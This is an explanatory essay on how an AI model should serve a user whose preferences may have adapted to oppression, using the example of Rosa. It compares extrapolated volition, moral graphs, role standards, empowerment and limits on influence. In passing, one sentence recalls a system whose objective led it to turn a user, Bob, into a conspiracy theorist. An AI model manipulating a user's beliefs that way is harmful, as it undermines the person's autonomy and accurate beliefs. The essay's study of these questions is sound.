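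Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when someone has come to want only what she can get. Jon Elster explored the idea in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. He distinguished this adaptation, which happens without the person noticing, from a deliberate decision to want less. Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women in poverty, who may accept hunger, violence or a lack of schooling because they have never had reason to expect anything better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen when they ask how an assistant should help someone whose preferences have adapted to an oppressive environment.

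Alice's diet and her burger order conflicted, which gave the assistant something to ask about. Rosa's preferences all agree. She says she is content, she chooses to spend her evenings at home, and when she reflects, she is glad that she doesn't want more. But the same circumstances may have shaped all three. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that Rosa would have chosen this life freely and a 50% chance that she has adapted to having no choice. If it expects 90% of people who would have chosen the life freely and 85% of those who have adapted to say they are content, hearing Rosa say so raises the probability that she would have chosen it freely only to 51%.

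This doesn't justify overruling her. Most people give up some hopes they can't fulfil, and a thirty-year-old who has stopped hoping to be a professional footballer doesn't need help. Rosa may love looking after her family. An assistant that decided for itself what she really wanted would also be running her life, as other people already do. A good proposal should help Rosa if she has adapted, without harming her if she hasn't.

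### What she would want if she knew more

An assistant could aim to learn informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she had better information or had thought harder. If Rosa wrongly believes the college charges fees or doesn't accept people her age, the assistant can correct her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution, because adapting to an oppressive environment is different from lacking information. Rosa may know all about the course and still not want it.

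Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, went much further. He was proposing a goal for a superintelligent AI acting on behalf of all humankind, not for a household assistant. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is really in box B. Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew the facts. The AI would work out what people would want if they:

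- knew more, as in Fred's case
- thought faster, so that they noticed better ways to get what they want
- were more like the people they wish they were
- had "grown up farther together", influencing one another along the way.

To illustrate the third condition, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If killing Steve would horrify Fred once his hatred had faded, it isn't part of his volition.

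The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. The majority wouldn't always prevail, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

Becoming more like the person she wishes she were could lead Rosa to want more for herself or less. If she wishes she were braver, her ideal self might take the course. But people have praised her for being selfless since she was thirteen, and if she wishes she were more selfless still, her ideal self might want even less than she does now. Adaptation can shape a person's ideals as well as her preferences, so idealising her may make the adaptation worse. Giving more weight to strong preferences could also disadvantage people who have learned to ask for little, unless the extrapolation first changes what they ask for.

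The result may also depend on the path Rosa's reflection takes. She might value her independence after a year at college, or take more pride in caring for her family after a year of talking to other carers. Both versions of her would have learned and reflected, and neither is obviously more ideal. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem and used *spread* for cases where someone's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable. He wanted the AI to leave options open in those cases until people had decided. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell the assistant which version of Rosa to help her become.

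*On the limits of idealized values* groups the problems with this kind of idealisation under three headings: indeterminacy, circularity and passivity. Rosa's two possible years illustrate indeterminacy, because different ways of idealising her give different answers. Choosing between those answers leads to circularity, because we need a standard for which version of Rosa is better, and her ideal self was supposed to provide it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people as they would wish, but Rosa's present wishes about this come from the same upbringing as her other preferences.

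The third problem, passivity, is that a person can't only try to discover what an ideal version of herself would choose. She also has to decide what kind of person to become. On this view, Rosa can ask what a wiser version of herself would advise, but she decides how much authority to give the advice.

An idealised self might also be alien to the real person. Fred, whose community has never heard of artificial intelligence, might not recognise a future version of himself who had learned enough to design an AI. Yudkowsky measures the *distance* of an extrapolated wish by how hard it would be to explain to the person now. The person would readily agree with a short-distance wish once it was explained, but would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible.

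Yudkowsky would give these distant selves more power to forbid than to demand. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, Rosa's distant self could warn her against signing away her inheritance, but would have less power to push her into a course of action. This rule protects people from alien goals, but it is better at preventing new harm than at undoing old harm.

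Yudkowsky also thinks that people who help a friend should go no further than what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to need different precautions, but the rule for friends seems safer for a household assistant, which can easily misjudge Rosa. The assistant would tell her about the course, explain why it might interest her, and accept her answer.

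According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered his proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. He thought he had conflated the question of what process an AI should start from with the question of what would make the world a nice place to live.

The proposal requires the AI to infer much more about a person than an assistance game does. The AI needs a model of Rosa's mind that can predict how she would develop in circumstances that never occur. It can't separate her values from her biases using her behaviour alone, and nobody can check its prediction against the ideal Rosa, because she doesn't exist.

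### Asking people which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that both Yudkowsky's proposal and the founding model of assistance games treat people as black boxes. They prefer to ask people about their values and record the answers in a form that anyone can inspect.

They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a choice, because she considers paying attention to them part of living well. This is more specific than "freedom" or "family". When someone chooses a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, checking that it is open is only a practical matter, while looking for somewhere intimate enough for a proper conversation reflects a value.

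Participants first chose one of three difficult questions that someone might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Participants said what the chatbot should consider in its answer, and GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they paid attention to in similar choices of their own. If they replied with a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it.

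GPT-4 turned the answers into a *values card*, which the participant could edit. One card about honesty includes choosing precise words and giving the other person openings to share what they know. The researchers report that 97% of participants produced a card, and that even people who start with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder" can do so.

The next stage compares the cards. A new value is wiser than an old one for a person in a particular context if she no longer needs the old value once she has learned to choose by the new one. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with other concerns. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three of these stories and said whether the character had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers added an arrow from the old value to the new one,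 labelled with the context. They call the resulting network a *moral graph*.

To find the top values, they used PageRank, an algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. It gives a value more credit for an arrow from a high-ranking value than for one from a low-ranking value. Suppose people think that A is wiser than both B and C, and that D is wiser than A. D ranks first, even though only one arrow points to it and two point to A. With PageRank's usual settings, D's score is about 22% higher than A's, because everyone who supported A has indirectly supported D. This assumes that a value wiser than A is also wiser than anything A improved on.

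The researchers tested the process, which typically took 15 minutes, on 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop. Participants agreed, for example, that it was wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints. Each participant saw their own value placed between one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair.

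The result most relevant to Rosa concerns people with first-hand experience. In 60 of the conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. They expressed "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other value, in 22% of those conversations. As the researchers added more arrows, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. Relevant experience may therefore count for more in a moral graph than in a vote, without anyone having to decide in advance who the experts are. But this is one value on one question, so it is only weak evidence that the method works.

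The stories are a bigger weakness. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so a participant who agreed may have been judging how well the story was told. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing other participants a story in which someone makes the opposite change would be a useful check. If they also approved of that change, the votes would be weak evidence of which value was wiser.

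In her interview, Rosa would probably talk about looking after her brothers, and the resulting card would describe a value she sincerely holds. A value she has never been able to act on is less likely to come up, although the question about people she admires might reveal it. The moral graph could help, because other carers may have contributed a value such as caring for others without giving up on yourself. But the ranking depends on who takes part. If most participants believe that a good daughter puts her family first, the graph could rank Rosa's adaptation as the wiser value. The assistant would still have to infer which context Rosa is in, and whether she would see the supposedly wiser value as an improvement on her own.

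### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest judging an assistant by the standards of its role. Rosa's preferences would still matter as information that a good assistant needs, but satisfying them would no longer define success. They argue that RLHF often works this way already. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge whether each one is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which one they would want for themselves.

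They accept that learning a reward function can be reasonable for a limited task, such as buying groceries, where people can usually weigh quality against cost. The difficulty comes with an assistant that helps with many parts of someone's life over a long time. A good one wouldn't assume that it knew the person's preferences. When options were hard to compare, it would help them choose without pretending to know which was best. It would let the person's values change without manipulating them, and would also consider other people's interests. Developers could train an assistant to meet these standards using people's judgements of what good assistance looks like.

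What counts as good help depends on the helper's role. A careers adviser who never mentioned the course to Rosa would be doing a bad job, but a recipe app that kept bringing up her education would be intrusive. A general assistant should probably mention the course, help her apply if she is interested, and drop the subject if she isn't. The assistant can do this without first deciding whether her contentment is adaptive, which is an advantage of this approach.

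The standards could still reflect unfair conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its standards. Rosa's father and neighbours might want household assistants to discourage women from studying, and Rosa might go along with them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to give priority to the people most affected when judging whether something is harmful, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. But people who have adapted to a harm may not know more about it. People who used to live as Rosa does and have since tried something else may be better judges.

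A defender of preferences could reply that role standards add nothing. Russell's definition covers preferences about complete futures, which include how the assistant treats a person. If Rosa wants honest advice, or wants to make her own mistakes, θ can include this. Following a standard that people would want an assistant to follow is part of satisfying their preferences, and it is hard to see why the assistant should impose one they wouldn't want even after careful reflection. Role standards would then be useful rules of thumb for an assistant that is unsure about θ.

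This reply shows that a preference model can represent respect for someone's autonomy, but it doesn't settle what to do when that person's preferences are incomplete or may change. Rosa may go on preferring her life at home if she stays, but come to prefer a new life if she takes the course. Someone who defends learning preferences needs a further rule for choosing between these two possible sets of preferences, and that rule will be a standard for how to treat people. Critics have a similar problem, because they would learn their standards from people's judgements, which may also be adaptive. The two sides might therefore collect much the same data. They disagree more about what could show that the data are a poor guide.

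Under either view, the assistant would still have to infer what Rosa needs and cares about. With role standards, it would also have to work out what role she has given it, since she may have wanted only a recipe app.

### Giving her more control

An assistant could also try to increase Rosa's control over her life without deciding what she should do with it. *Empowerment* is a measure of how strongly a person's actions influence what happens next. As Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, explain, researchers often calculate it as the mutual information between actions and outcomes:

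I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is what she does, S′ is what happens next, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when many things could happen. The second is the uncertainty that remains once we know what she did, so subtracting it leaves the part that depends on what she does.

Suppose Rosa can spend the evening at home or at her sister's, and is equally likely to choose either. If she always ends up where she chose to go, her empowerment is 1 bit. If the assistant finds buses to the college and the library, she has four equally likely choices and her empowerment is 2 bits. But if her father decides where she goes regardless of what she chooses, her empowerment is 0 bits, and finding more buses doesn't change that.

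This measure is attractive in Rosa's case because it doesn't depend on how content she says she is. Sen and Nussbaum similarly judge human welfare by what people are able to do and be, not only by how satisfied they are.

But the formula treats all outcomes as equally important. A choice among sixteen equally likely brands of washing powder counts as 4 bits, twice as much as Rosa's choice of four places to spend the evening. An assistant that maximised empowerment might therefore concentrate on the washing powder. To avoid this, its developers would have to specify which differences matter to her, which would mean learning about θ after all.

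More options can also be harmful. Alice asked her assistant to refuse burgers because she wanted fewer choices at moments when she expected to choose badly. If Rosa gained the power to sign over her savings, her father might pressure her to do it. And most worthwhile choices close off others. Taking the course would use up many of Rosa's evenings, so an assistant that always tried to keep as many options open as possible might advise her not to enrol.

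College may also be open to someone in practice but useless to her if she is convinced that it isn't for people like her. Kanwal and Tran argue that empowerment should cover an assistant's effects on a person's beliefs and preferences, as well as on what she can do in the outside world.

They would make empowerment a priority when the assistant is uncertain about a person's preferences, or when those preferences are unstable or in conflict. This might not help Rosa. Everything she says and does suggests the same preferences, so the assistant will probably be confident about what she wants and see little need to give her more options. To avoid this, the assistant would have to doubt whether her consistent preferences are a good guide to what is best for her. More of the same evidence wouldn't create that doubt, so the designers would have to build it in from the start.

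### Governing how preferences form

Empowerment is only one part of Kanwal and Tran's proposal. They argue that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers need to decide what kinds of influence to allow. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. All four can change, and people form them partly by interacting with other people and with technology.

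Even asking a question can influence someone. Kanwal and Tran point to experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died. The interviews for the moral graph may likewise have helped form some of the values they recorded. Kanwal and Tran therefore separate what an assistant does from how its designers set up the interaction. If Rosa's assistant begins every conversation by asking what needs doing at home, it may influence what she thinks about before it recommends anything.

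In their model, the assistant tries to improve a person's well-being as far as it can estimate it, but it must satisfy five constraints:

| Constraint | What it asks of the assistant | What it might mean for Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between the layers of her preferences within a limit | Avoid the course if it would set ambition against duty |
| Reflective endorsement | Avoid leaving her with regrets at the end | She may approve whether she stays at home or studies |
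| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences close to what they would be under a chosen baseline | Depends on the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't make her factual beliefs less accurate | Telling her that the course is free is allowed |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Preserve her options when it is unclear what she wants | Has little effect if her wishes seem clear |

Inner coherence could work against people in Rosa's position. Someone who begins to question an unfair arrangement may feel torn for a while, even if she is better off in the end. Designers could tolerate more conflict, but they would have to decide how much. Reflective endorsement relies on the preferences she ends up with, so on its own it would have the same problem as the objective that led a system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Kanwal and Tran rely on the other constraints to rule out that kind of influence.

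Bounded influence is the constraint that does most to limit manipulation. At each time t, it compares the person's expected preferences under the assistant's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where d is a measure of distance. Designers set one limit for Δ at each step and another for the total over time. Suppose that without the assistant, the weight Rosa gives to her own education would stay at 0.2, and that with the assistant it rises by 0.05 a month. After six months, Δ is 0.30 and the monthly values add up to 1.05. The assistant would satisfy a limit of 0.4 at each step but break a limit of 1 on the total.

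The formula has two flaws. Kanwal and Tran want the limit at each step to restrict the speed of change, but Δ measures how far her preferences have moved from the baseline, so a sudden jump of 0.3 would satisfy a limit of 0.4 just as a gradual rise would. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant that was equally likely to raise or lower the weight by 0.1 would appear to have no influence. Designers could fix both flaws by limiting the change from one step to the next and by comparing the full range of likely preferences.

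Choosing the baseline is harder. If it is an assistant that intervenes as little as possible, the constraint will tend to protect whatever preferences Rosa has now, including adaptive ones. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough when someone's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination, addiction or violence, and say that intervention may then be necessary to preserve that person's agency.

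Kanwal and Tran also suggest that the baseline could vary with the setting. In education, for example, designers could compare an AI system with a human tutor. If Rosa's baseline were a good careers adviser, the assistant could tell her about the course and encourage her to visit the college. But designers who choose this baseline have already decided what kind of advice she ought to receive. Kanwal and Tran don't claim to avoid such judgements, but they want designers to make them openly so that others can examine and dispute them.

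Of all these proposals, Kanwal and Tran's probably requires the most detailed continuing inference about the user. The assistant would have to estimate Rosa's beliefs, her well-being and all four layers of her preferences, and predict how each would develop with and without its help. Researchers could estimate average effects by randomly giving the assistant to some people and not others, but this wouldn't show how Rosa would have changed without it. Kanwal and Tran sketch the problem and leave open how to measure most of these things.

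Changing what Rosa wants could also leave her worse off if her circumstances stay the same. If her father would stop her from going to the college, an assistant that persuaded her to want the course would only make her unhappy at home. The assistant would do better to ask first about practical obstacles, such as whether she could get to the college safely and who would make dinner, and then whether she would like to try a few classes before deciding. If she tried them and still preferred her evenings at home, her contentment would be much better evidence of what she wants than it is now.
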